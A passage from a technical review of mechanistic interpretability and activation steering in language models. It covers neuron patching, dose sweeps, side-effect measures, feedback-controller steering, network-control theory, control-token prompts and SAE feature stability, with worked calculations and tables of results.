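The edit raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so it does more than damage the right answer. For comparison, Yavuz chose a second group of neurons for each chain, based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing this group lowered the answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the bridge's by only 2.7. On a question about the birthplace of the Mona Lisa's painter, zeroing them made Qwen3-1.7B answer "France", which is neither the right answer nor the bridge.

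The control with values from other prompts gives a mixed result this time. When Yavuz patched the chosen neurons with their values from another chain's two-step question, the margin fell by a median of 0.85 to 0.92 of its normal size. That is about half the effect of the intended patch, though the confidence intervals are wide (0.02 to 1.40 in Qwen3-1.7B). Much of the intended patch's effect may therefore come from disrupting the answer, and Yavuz does not claim that these neurons represent only the bridge.

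There is still good evidence that the groups are specific to their chains. The same neurons had little effect on other chains when patched from those chains' own one-step questions. They should have worked there too if the patch merely made the model treat the question as a one-step question. When the original question was rephrased, the rank correlation between the subsets' effects on the original and rephrased versions was at least 0.97 in all three models.

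Few of the groups needed all 12 neurons to flip the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, so no small subset stood out as the mechanism, and the minimum size depended on where the margin crossed zero.

An additive model fitted the effects well, but its slopes were 0.78 to 0.83, so neurons patched together typically had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their individual effects. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the detection threshold, which was at least 5% of the full effect. These findings are compatible because a group of 12 neurons contains 66 pairs, and a shortfall of one fifth spread evenly over them is about 0.4% of the full effect per pair, far too little to detect.

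The disjoint subsets are less certain than the flips of the full group because Yavuz identified them from the margin alone and did not check whether they change the written answer. Yavuz did have Qwen3-1.7B write an answer with each of four four-neuron subsets for the Lion King chain. All four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common. The count of three chains for that model was four until Yavuz stopped treating exact ties as flips.

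### Does a confident model have fewer alternatives?

Of the flipped chains, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz presents this as exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results. The difference might suggest that the model stores facts with larger margins in fewer places.

Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the effects add. With a margin of 1.5, any two neurons flip the answer, so the group divides into six disjoint pairs. With a margin of 5.5, flipping the answer takes six neurons, so the group divides into two disjoint sets. With a margin of 7.5, it takes eight, so any two sets that flip the answer must overlap. The neurons are equally interchangeable in all three cases.

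The limit also affected Yavuz's data. For the Lion King question, the smallest flipping subsets had eight neurons in Llama and seven in Gemma, so disjoint alternatives were impossible. Gemma's seven of eight is therefore the highest count it could have had. A larger candidate group would test confident answers more fairly, as would a threshold set as a share of the group's full effect, because that threshold doesn't become harder to reach as the margin grows.

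### How many prompts a claim needs

Asiaee recommends stating which prompts and which edits a claim covers before estimating anything. Each test draws one prompt and one edit from these declared populations and gives a score between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average score. It has to specify the edits because zeroing and swapping the same neurons can give very different results, as in Yavuz's first study.

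If the number of tests is fixed in advance, an average is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests. Asiaee notes that yes–no scores also allow exact binomial intervals, which are tighter for small samples. Ten flips in 11 chains are compatible with a true rate from 59% to nearly 100%. This range assumes the chains are a random sample, but Yavuz wrote them by hand and kept only those the model could solve.

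The calculation is invalid if the experimenter keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability. A simple version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test, so the total is at most δ however long the experiment runs. With this version, the margin of error is 0.11 after 738 tests and falls to 0.05 after about 4,200. A version that adapts to the observed variance reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

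Experimenters may also want to concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if they still draw some edits from the declared population and reweight the scores. Suppose 10% of donor prompts are suspicious, and the experimenter draws half the donors from the whole population and half from the suspicious ones. Suspicious donors then make up 55% of the tests, so each of their scores gets a weight of 0.10/0.55 = 0.18. The others get 0.90/0.45 = 2. Testing more suspicious donors finds failures sooner, and the weights keep this from inflating the estimated failure rate.

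Searching thousands of subsets adds another source of error, because the smallest one that passes may have done so by chance on the prompts used. The experimenter can choose the subset on one batch of prompts and confirm it on another. If the test is monotone, confirming that four neurons form a subset-minimal set requires testing only five sets: the full set, which must pass, and its four three-neuron subsets, which must fail. Dividing the 5% error probability among the five tests raises the number of fresh prompts needed from 738 to about 1,060, or about 5,300 model runs across the five sets.

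### Reporting a set when several work

Studies other than Yavuz's have also found several working sets. Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who enumerated every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks. They generally found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. In large language models, according to Yavuz, Chen and colleagues found structurally different sparse circuits for the same task, including one in which no single connection was necessary.

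Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. This is compatible with flips caused by one or two neurons, because an edit that destroys a fact has to interrupt every path, whereas Yavuz's patch also supplies a rival answer and only has to make that answer score higher than the original. Because of this redundancy, the smallest set that removes a behaviour can be large even when many small sets can produce a different one.

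The phrase "the minimal set" is accurate only if the group contains exactly one subset-minimal set. For a monotone test, this means that the core works on its own. Even then, the set is unique only among the candidates the experimenter tried. Yavuz's selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed some that work only in combination. If there are several subset-minimal sets, each is *a* minimal set and shows that a small edit is sufficient. Claims about what the behaviour requires should rest on the core, which may be empty.

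Yavuz recommends reporting a control that uses values from other prompts, the distribution of sizes among working sets, and the margin before editing. It would also help to name the core and say how many candidates the search considered. In the Lion King example in Qwen3-1.7B, patching four of 12 preselected neurons at the last token, with values from the one-step question, is enough to make the model answer "Simba". No three of the 12 reverse the margin. At least four sets of four produce the answer, and those four sets share two neurons.

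## Setting the strength and measuring side effects

Unlike patching, an edit that adds fixed directions has no natural strength, so the experimenter has to find one that is high enough to change the behaviour but low enough to keep the text coherent.

### Sweeping the dose

In a dose sweep, the experimenter keeps the set, the directions and the relative strengths fixed, and multiplies all the strengths by one number γ, the dose. Zhang ran the edited model at ten doses from −1 to 2, where 1 is the fitted strength, and measured progress as

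P(γ) = (M(γ) − M_source) / (M_target − M_source)

Here M(γ) is the average margin at dose γ, M_source is the average without the edit, and M_target is the average target. Progress is 0 if the average doesn't change, 1 if it reaches the target, and negative if the edit moves it away from the target. Because progress uses averages, opposite errors on different prompts can cancel out. For example, the Seattle edit has a progress of 1.07 despite a relative error of 0.36.

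The invented sweep below therefore includes both measures. Its last column shows fluency as the distinct-bigram ratio, which is the number of different adjacent word pairs in the output divided by the total number of pairs. The phrase "the city the city the city" has five pairs but only two different ones, so its ratio is 0.4.

| Dose | Progress | Relative target error | Off-target KL | Distinct bigrams |
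|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.00005 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.0002 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.00045 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.0008 | 0.92 |
| 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.0013 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.0031 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

With Zhang's tolerances of 0.4 for target error and 0.001 for KL divergence, only the doses 0.75 and 1 pass. Someone who looked at progress alone might choose 1.5, where the text has started to repeat itself. At 2 the text has collapsed and the target behaviour is lost. The working range begins between 0.5 and 0.75 and ends between 1 and 1.25, so a finer sweep of those two gaps would locate its edges. Choosing a dose is also a form of fitting, so the chosen dose needs to be checked on fresh prompts.

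Between doses of 0.25 and 1, doubling the dose roughly doubles progress but quadruples the side effects, as measured by KL divergence. This is typical of small edits, because the KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the change to the logits. The faster growth in side effects is a reason to prefer the lower end of the working range.

### What a given KL divergence looks like

Suppose the unedited model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" (80%), "a" (10%) or "located" (10%), and the edit changes these probabilities to 60%, 20% and 20%. The KL divergence is

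0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.230 − 0.069 − 0.069 = 0.092

This is 92 times Zhang's limit, although "Paris" is still the most likely answer. The divergence measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the answer got worse. It can also fail to show which tokens gained the lost probability. If an edit takes 5% of each likely token's probability and gives it all to a token that had almost none, the divergence is about 0.05, whether the new token is a harmless synonym or gibberish. It is therefore worth reading some of the edited outputs too.

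### Zhang's dose curves and off-target results

Zhang's refusal experiment shows that a dose curve can rise steadily even when the edit misses its target. The edit was supposed to raise the word-choice score for refusal on harmless instructions to its level on paired harmful ones. Zhang swept the dose for three selection methods, each with pair-specific and fixed directions and eight random seeds, which gave 48 curves. In all 48, every increase in dose increased the score (Spearman's ρ = 1), but none of the edits met the target tolerance at dose 1, where the average relative errors were between 0.77 and 0.93.

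Spearman's ρ compares only orderings, so an edit that achieves 1% of the required change per unit of dose can also have ρ = 1. A higher dose might have helped, but probably not enough within Zhang's range. If the response were linear and equally well aimed on every prompt, an error of 0.77 would fall to about 0.55 at a dose of 2 and reach 0.4 only at a dose of about 2.7.

The multiple-choice curves were less orderly. With fixed directions on the science and technology questions, each selection method produced four curves that rose almost steadily with dose and four that fell almost steadily. In half the runs, a stronger edit therefore moved the answers further in the wrong direction. No positive dose can correct this, but a sweep over doses reveals the problem immediately.

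Zhang measured off-target change at dose 1 on the same 32 multiple-choice MMLU questions for every seed. The table gives the range of averages across the three selection methods.

| Edit | Directions | Mean KL divergence | Edits whose mean was within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, humanities | Pair-specific | 0.110–0.497 | 0 of 24 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | Pair-specific | 0.119–0.582 | 0 of 24 |
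| Sentiment | Fixed | 0.0055–0.0116 | 0 of 24 |
| Refusal score | Fixed | 0.0011–0.0087 | 4 of 24 |

For two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.11 corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 72–28, and 0.58 to a shift to about 91–9. The multiple-choice edits clearly exceeded the limit, but these figures are a poor estimate of how much the edits would disturb unrelated text. The "unrelated" prompts were also multiple-choice questions, and the edit used a direction computed from each question's own answer options, so much of the measured change may be the intended effect appearing on prompts where it wasn't wanted. The results also don't show how little off-target change a small edit could cause, because the fit didn't penalize such change.

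The four edits that passed are not much of a success either. Their side effects were small because they barely changed their target, the refusal score. All four came from Driver-OMP, which had an average target error of 0.93 on that score.

### The control-window law

The sensible range of doses for a sweep depends on the model, because a strength of 50 may be tiny in one model and destructive in another. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) proposes a common scale for edits to single MLP neurons. Leverage is the ability of a dose, or of an attribution score, to move the model's internal state. Reach is the coherent change in behaviour that follows. The paper's main claim is that a neuron can have plenty of leverage but no reach.

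Let r be the residual stream at the edited layer and v the fixed vector that the neuron adds to it per unit of activation. The edit adds tv, where t is the dose. Because normalisation removes the stream's length before later layers read it, Liu tracks how far the edit turns the stream towards v. The natural unit of dose is

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

which is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the stream. Liu calls it the coherence budget. If g = t/B and v is perpendicular to r, as it nearly always is, Pythagoras's theorem gives the cosine of the angle between the edited stream and v:

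cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The behaviour changes once cos θ passes a trigger value, and the text collapses once cos θ passes a ceiling, so coherent control is possible only if the trigger is below the ceiling. Suppose the stream has length 100 and v has length 2, so that B = 50. A trigger of 0.3 then corresponds to a dose of about 16. If the text collapses at 1.5 budgets, which is a dose of 75, the ceiling is 0.83. Doses between about 16 and 75 therefore change the behaviour without collapsing the text.

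Liu concedes that the inequality is close to a definition. The law is informative only if one can calculate the two edges in advance, which is only partly possible. To find the ceiling, Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each model until the text collapsed, as measured by the distinct-bigram ratio. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, this happened on average at 1.4 to 1.8 budgets. In Gemma-3-4B it happened at 0.31, apparently because almost all of that model's stream length lies along one dimension, so even a modest edit overwhelms the rest. In the example above, Gemma's text would collapse at a dose of 15.5, just before the trigger.

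No comparable rule predicts the trigger, so it has to be found by experiment. It was around 0.3 for switching the language or the arithmetic operation, and around 0.6 for a neuron that makes Qwen3.5-2B answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible".

On 15 neurons not used to develop the law, Liu predicted the ceiling with an average error of 0.14 on the cosine scale. Liu's predictions of whether each neuron could steer were right for 11 of the 15, but always answering "yes" would have been right for 10. When a neuron never changes the behaviour, Liu classifies it as having no reachable trigger rather than as a failure of the law, which makes the law harder to refute. The law is more useful for choosing which doses to test in a sweep than for replacing the sweep.

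Two harmless examples illustrate steering inside the window. Neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when it should add. The switch begins at a cosine of about 0.3, and the output starts to break down at about 0.75. Neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the output from English to Chinese. For each neuron, Liu dosed ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets, and none produced the switch at any dose.

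Editing other neurons breaks the model without steering it. Some of these neurons, as in Gemma, have a ceiling below the trigger. Others are in the last tenth of the layers, where too little computation remains for the edit to change the behaviour before the text collapses. Gemma also rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so raising a neuron's own activation cannot turn the stream beyond a cosine of 0.19, which is too little to steer or break the model.

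The selection methods described earlier can miss the multiplication neuron. It ranked last of 61 neurons by gradient, so anyone selecting from a first-order effect table would have discarded it. Its effect also does not appear in the next token, since no prompt switched to multiplication within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 doses. An experimenter who sweeps the dose while reading only the next token could conclude that the neuron does nothing. Liu found such neurons by comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then testing the candidates at calibrated doses.

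The ceiling marks where output collapses, but damage can begin at much lower strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's edit of strength 500 in Qwen3-1.7B amounts to only 0.32 budgets if the feature's direction has length one, yet it left most samples less than fully coherent. The distinct-bigram ratio detects repetition but misses fluent nonsense. Liu found that it also falls in fluent passages longer than about 128 tokens, which wrongly indicates collapse.

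### Proportional, integral and derivative feedback

One fixed dose may be too strong at one layer and too weak at the next. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a standard tool from engineering, the PID controller, and treat the model's layers as steps in time. The error at layer k is

r(k) = (average activation on target prompts) − (average activation on source prompts)

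which is the familiar difference of means. The vector added at that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The gains K_p, K_i and K_d set the weights of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. With only the proportional term, the method is ordinary difference-of-means steering at every layer. In the version they tested on toxicity, Nguyen and colleagues compute r(k) after applying the edits at earlier layers, so each layer's vector depends on the effects of the earlier edits.

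Proportional steering leaves a remaining error whenever the layers keep pushing the activations away from the target. For small deviations, the average error e follows

e(k+1) = A e(k) − A u(k) + w

where A describes how the layer passes on a change and w is the disturbance it adds. Take a single number with A = 1, w = 1 and an initial error of 4. With K_p = 0.5, the error goes 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and settles at 2. At that level the correction exactly balances the disturbance, and a smaller error would produce too small a correction.

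The integral term removes this remainder by adding up past errors. With K_i = 0.1, the error goes 4, 3, 2.1, 1.35, 0.77, 0.34, 0.05 and then −0.13. It overshoots because the accumulated sum is still large when the error reaches zero, and it returns to zero later. The derivative term weakens the push while the error is falling quickly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the derivative term does not make the first overshoot larger, and that the integral term cancels only disturbances that the edit can reach through the layer.

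The test used 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. "P only" in the table is Mean-AcT, an existing method that also computes its vectors layer by layer.

| | Gemma-2-2B: unedited | P only | PID | Llama-3-8B: unedited | P only | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs, classifier (%) | 4.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 5.80 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Toxic outputs, language-model judge (%) | 13.42 | 3.23 | 2.90 | 15.00 | 5.09 | 4.36 |
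| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from proportional steering alone. The further gain from PID was no larger than the spread reported across ten runs, and in Gemma perplexity was slightly higher and accuracy lower. Toxicity fell by a factor of about eight as measured by the classifier, but by factors of 4.6 and 3.4 as measured by the judge, although the paper claims reductions of about eight times under both measures.

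The "feedback" also operates only while the vectors are being computed. Nguyen and colleagues compute them from averages over training prompts, then apply the same vectors to every new prompt, whatever the model's activations are. The controller reduces a distance between average activations, which may shrink without the behaviour reaching its target. Zhang's controller instead adjusts the dose according to the measured behaviour. The PID edits are also dense and act at every layer, whereas a set of eight edits would give the integral term far fewer steps to accumulate and correct an error.

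### Predicting side effects before the edit

Sweeping every candidate takes many model runs, so it would help to know in advance which features have large side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction at strength 1 and measured stability and collateral. Stability is high if the edit changes the logits in a similar direction in every context. Collateral is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05. For the main comparisons, Duan divided collateral by the size of the change in logits.

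The predictors of side effects can be computed without steering the model. They include how similar a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits when the later layers are skipped. Steering a feature should also affect features with similar directions, and in GPT-2 small this similarity was the best single predictor of side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was the direct effect on the logits.

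The combined predictors correlated with the measured number of disturbed features, with rank correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.6 means that the predictions order two randomly chosen features correctly about 70% of the time. Duan then used the predictions to pick groups of "clean" and "messy" features and steered with them in new contexts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction.

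| Model | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect: clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 * | 3.49 / 4.01 * |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 * | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 * |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.21 / 0.28 * |

Cutting collateral by about a quarter, as in Llama, would be useful, but the reduction in Gemma is tiny. The useful predictors differ between models, so an experimenter has to steer with a few hundred features in the model being studied to train the predictor. The advantage may also depend on steering strength. In GPT-2 small, the clean group had clearly lower collateral at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but the difference faded at 2. These predictions can help rank candidates, but the chosen edit still needs its own sweep.

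### Do fewer edits cause fewer side effects?

The number of edits is a poor guide to the damage they do. In Liu's experiments, editing one neuron can make the output collapse, and in Duan's, edits that each use one feature at the same strength have different side effects. In Zhang's multiple-choice experiments, every selection method could choose up to eight attention heads, but the highest mean KL divergence was four to five times the lowest. The medians were almost the same, at 0.05 to 0.06. A few extreme prompts, with divergences of up to 17.7, account for most of the difference in means, so two edits with the same size limit can differ mainly in how much damage they do on rare prompts.

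Zhang also tested a single head on the refusal score. Its mean divergence was about 0.0000005, but it had almost no effect on the target, so the low divergence is not evidence in favour of small edits. Side effects can be compared fairly only between edits that change the target by the same amount.

Larger sets can do less damage than smaller ones for the same progress, because spreading a small edit over more candidates can lower its KL divergence as well as its energy. If ten equally effective candidates with additive effects share the edit equally, the total divergence is a tenth of a single-candidate edit's when their side effects on the logits are unrelated, and the same when their side effects are identical. Smaller sets do better when the extra candidates are less effective or have more side effects than the first, which is common further down a ranking.

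Adding more edits does not lower the risk of collapse if each keeps its original dose. Sixteen perpendicular neurons in one layer, each at 0.4 budgets, together add a vector 1.6 times as long as the residual stream. Most models in Liu's experiments collapsed at around that strength when a single neuron was edited. Yet the cosine between each neuron's direction and the edited stream is only 0.21, below the level that usually triggers the intended effect. If the same limits apply to combined edits, the text could collapse before any of the sixteen neurons has its intended effect.

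An experimenter can test the assumption by fitting sets of one, two, four and eight candidates and adjusting each set's dose until progress reaches the same level, say 0.9. The experimenter can then compare the sets' average and worst KL divergence on the preservation prompts. If a single candidate cannot reach 0.9 before the text degrades, its low side effects at a weaker dose are irrelevant.

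## Why selected features do not behave like fixed nodes in a controlled network

Zhang calls the features in a selected set "driver nodes". The term comes from network control, which studies how few nodes need an outside input to steer a whole network. For some versions of this problem, fast algorithms find a provably minimum set in networks of thousands of nodes, which no search for small edits can do. However, these algorithms rest on assumptions that mostly do not hold when the nodes are a language model's features.

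### Driver nodes in a linear network

Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer (2019), in *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks*, describe the standard set-up. Every node has a state that changes over time according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the N nodes, and the entry of A in row i and column j gives the strength with which node j influences node i. The inputs are u, and B determines which nodes receive them. The network is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Kalman's test says that this is possible exactly when the matrix

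[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

has rank N. B describes where the inputs arrive directly, AB where they arrive after one link, and so on.

In the chain 1→2→3, with link strengths a and b and one input at node 1, the columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0, a, 0) and (0, 0, ab). They are independent, so the rank is 3 and one input is enough to control all three nodes. If node 1 instead feeds both 2 and 3, with strengths a and b, the columns become (1, 0, 0), (0, a, b) and (0, 0, 0), and the rank is only 2. If this network starts at rest, node 3 is b/a times node 2 for any input. Moving nodes 2 and 3 independently requires a second input at one of them.

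The exact link strengths are often unknown, so a network counts as structurally controllable if some choice of nonzero strengths would pass Kalman's test. Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed in 2011 that the minimum number of drivers follows from a maximum matching, which is the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. The drivers are the nodes at which no matched link ends. In the chain, both links can be in the matching, so node 1 is the only driver. In the fork, both links start at node 1, so the matching can contain only one of them. The drivers are then node 1 and either node 2 or node 3, which gives two minimum driver sets.

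The number of drivers needed can change when nodes decay in ways the diagram doesn't show. Suppose nodes 2 and 3 of the fork also decay by themselves, at rates p and q. The third column becomes (0, −pa, −qb), and the rank is 3 whenever p and q differ. A single driver is then enough, because the effects of past inputs fade at different speeds in the two nodes.

Minimum sets are often not unique. In *Module control of network analysis in psychopathology*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a related rule that requires every node to be a driver or a neighbour of one. They found 27 minimum sets in a network of 37 questionnaire items on mood, anxiety, sleep and stress. Together, the sets used 24 of the items, and only one item was in all 27 sets. These counts are meaningful because each item is the same question in every set.

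### Controlling part of the state, or choosing between attractors

Often only some of the nodes need to be controlled. Target control multiplies each block of Kalman's matrix by a matrix C that selects the quantities of interest, and the rank of the resulting matrix must equal the number of those quantities. In the fork, node 1 alone can control node 3 if the state of node 2 doesn't matter.

Controlling a network through a feedback vertex set can work even when the network's equations are nonlinear. A feedback vertex set is a set of nodes whose removal leaves the network without loops. Many nonlinear systems settle into one of several attractors, which are states or repeating cycles that the system returns to after a small disturbance. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved in 2013 that, in a broad class of systems, holding the nodes in a feedback vertex set to their values on an attractor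 eventually brings every other node onto that attractor. The experimenter also has to hold any nodes that receive no links from the rest of the network.

Suppose two genes suppress each other, and the second also activates a third. The system has two stable states, with either the first gene or the second highly active. The only loop runs between the first two genes, so we can move the system into the first state by holding the first gene's activity high, without knowing the strength of any link. The second gene's activity then falls, and so does the third's.

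### What these methods would select in a language model

Zhang represents one forward pass as a directed graph, which has no cycles because each layer takes input only from earlier ones. The smallest feedback vertex set of such a graph is empty, so it contains no feature, neuron or head. The only nodes left to fix are those without incoming links, the token vectors of the prompt. The theorem still holds here, but it implies only that the prompt determines the activations.

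Maximum matching is no more helpful. In a stack of equally wide layers where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the matching can cover every layer except the first. The minimum driver set is then the entire input vector, whether the behaviour being steered is translation, refusal or recalling the location of the Colosseum.

Kalman's test also assumes that an input can act repeatedly while the same matrix A keeps operating. One driver can control the chain because its early inputs have reached node 3 by the time its later ones arrive at nodes 1 and 2. A forward pass computes each activation once, and every layer applies a different function. If the chain is part of a forward pass, one edit of size u at node 1 changes node 2 by au and node 3 by abu. Setting all three values independently takes three edits, although one driver is enough under network control.

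Generating text creates loops, because each generated token becomes part of the next input. The model also caches the keys and values from earlier positions, which later positions read. If we draw each component as one node for all time steps, the generated token is the only path from the last layers back to the first. Each cache also forms a loop with itself, because it carries its contents forward. Removing the token and the caches breaks every loop, so together they form a feedback vertex set. Fixing the token to the desired value at each step would mean writing the answer for the model.

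Target control is the closest match, since a steering experiment usually aims to change a readout rather than set every activation. For one prompt and a single-number readout, however, the minimum set always has one member to first order, because any candidate with a nonzero effect is enough. Finding a small set becomes an interesting problem only with several prompts, limits on side effects and energy, or strongly nonlinear responses.

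Several prompts that share one strength behave like the fork. Candidate A in the earlier effect table raised one margin by 4 and another by 1 per unit of strength, so it always moves them in a ratio of about 4 to 1. If both need to rise by 4, the edit needs a second candidate. A set passes Zhang's counterpart of Kalman's test if it can produce the wanted changes according to the effect table, and if the smallest energy that does so is within the limit. The energy limit rules out pairs like the near-duplicates A and B, which need far too much energy to fit the changes exactly.

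### Control through the prompt

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of internal nodes by treating the prompt as the control input. The system's state is all the text so far, which grows by one token at each step. The experimenter places up to k control tokens before a fixed piece of text and lets the model continue. An output is reachable if some choice of control tokens makes the model produce it. The paper excludes the trivial solution in which the experimenter writes the output directly.

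The search for control tokens used Wikipedia texts of 8 to 32 tokens and three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. It built prompts of up to three tokens greedily, and used gradients to suggest replacement tokens for prompts of four to ten tokens.

| Desired next token | Reached with at most 10 control tokens |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the article | At least 97%, all three models |
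| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85%, all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46%, Falcon-7B |

The actual next token is the easiest target because it is often among the model's top guesses. The last row is more surprising, because among the tokens the search could reach, those the model considered least likely did not need longer prompts than the others. The percentages are lower bounds, since a suitable prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one.

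Bhargava and colleagues also prove a condition under which an attention layer cannot reach a target output. Without control tokens, the layer's output at some position has a component perpendicular to the desired output. Each control token can offset this component by at most γ, a number that depends on the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors. If the component is longer than kγ, k tokens are not enough. With a length of 6 and γ = 0.5, for example, no prompt of 11 or fewer control tokens can produce the desired output. The bound covers one attention layer and may be very loose, since γ grows exponentially with the size of the query and key weights.

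These results show that short inputs can strongly affect a single next token, but they provide little evidence that this control is reusable. The search found a new prompt for every combination of text and target, and no test checked whether a prompt worked on other texts or what else it changed. Experiments on internal edits show the same gap between control tailored to one case and control that carries over to others.

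### How stable a feature is

A network's nodes exist before anyone analyses it, whereas SAE features depend on the training run that produced them. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An edit to a set of features selected from one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed.

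The number of edits can also depend on the dictionary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, d₃ equals 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Adding 2d₃ is one edit, but in a dictionary without d₃ the same change is 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, which is two. The model receives the same vector either way, so a saved steering vector keeps working after the SAE is retrained, but a claim that the behaviour needs one feature may no longer hold.

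Feature splitting has the same effect on the count. Absorption causes a less visible problem, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes using features for the first letter of a word. A feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a feature specific to "short" carries the information about the letter instead.

The sparsity penalty can favour merging features that activate together. Suppose "short" activates two perpendicular unit directions, one for the letter and one for the word, each with a value of 1. Using a separate feature for each direction gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the merged feature. Clamping the letter feature to zero then leaves the letter information in "short" untouched. An edit to one feature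 could therefore work on every prompt used to fit it and fail on a word those prompts did not include.

A model can also change how it uses a direction while the dictionary stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mainly happened with statements relevant to the conversation. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. This is a more serious problem than disagreement between dictionaries because it affects the edit itself, not only its description.

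Evidence from image models is more encouraging. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an SAE on the last layer before the classifier in ResNet-18, a small network fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of object. For each class, the method takes the feature with the largest average value and uses it to reduce the classifier's weights:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's component along the coordinate that the weight reads, and α is the strength. Suppressing the "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and left the other classes almost unchanged. The learned features varied across ten SAE initialisations, but the effect of the edit was consistent.

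This shows that a procedure can be stable even though its intermediate features are not. Each dictionary may number and divide its features differently, but the procedure selects the feature that dominates on churches, and probably finds nearly the same direction every time. The setting was also favourable, because with ten distinct classes and only the classifier left to run, later layers had little opportunity to change the effect. On a dataset with 100 classes, the classes shared more features and the side effects were larger. Flovik's edits also change the weights permanently, so they are not direct evidence about steering a language model at run time.

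### Keeping the sites but not the edit

Attention heads and whole layers don't depend on a dictionary, so edits to them should carry over to new prompts if unstable features were the only obstacle. Zhang tested this with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 16 questions to select an edit and 16 others to evaluate it, with four random seeds per category. The candidates were the same 108 sites as in the earlier multiple-choice comparison.

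One test kept the selected sites but computed new pair-specific directions and refitted the strengths to the new questions' targets. The other froze the sites, strengths, dose and averaged directions. The table shows mean recovery, the share of the gap in average margin between source and target prompts that the edit closes.

| Sites chosen by | Humanities, refitted | Humanities, frozen | Science and technology, refitted | Science and technology, frozen |
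|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.992 | 0.021 | 0.987 | 0.024 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.995 | 0.033 | 0.944 | 0.038 |
| Top-k | 1.078 | 0.028 | 1.075 | 0.031 |
| Random choice | 0.758 | 0.022 | 0.744 | 0.041 |

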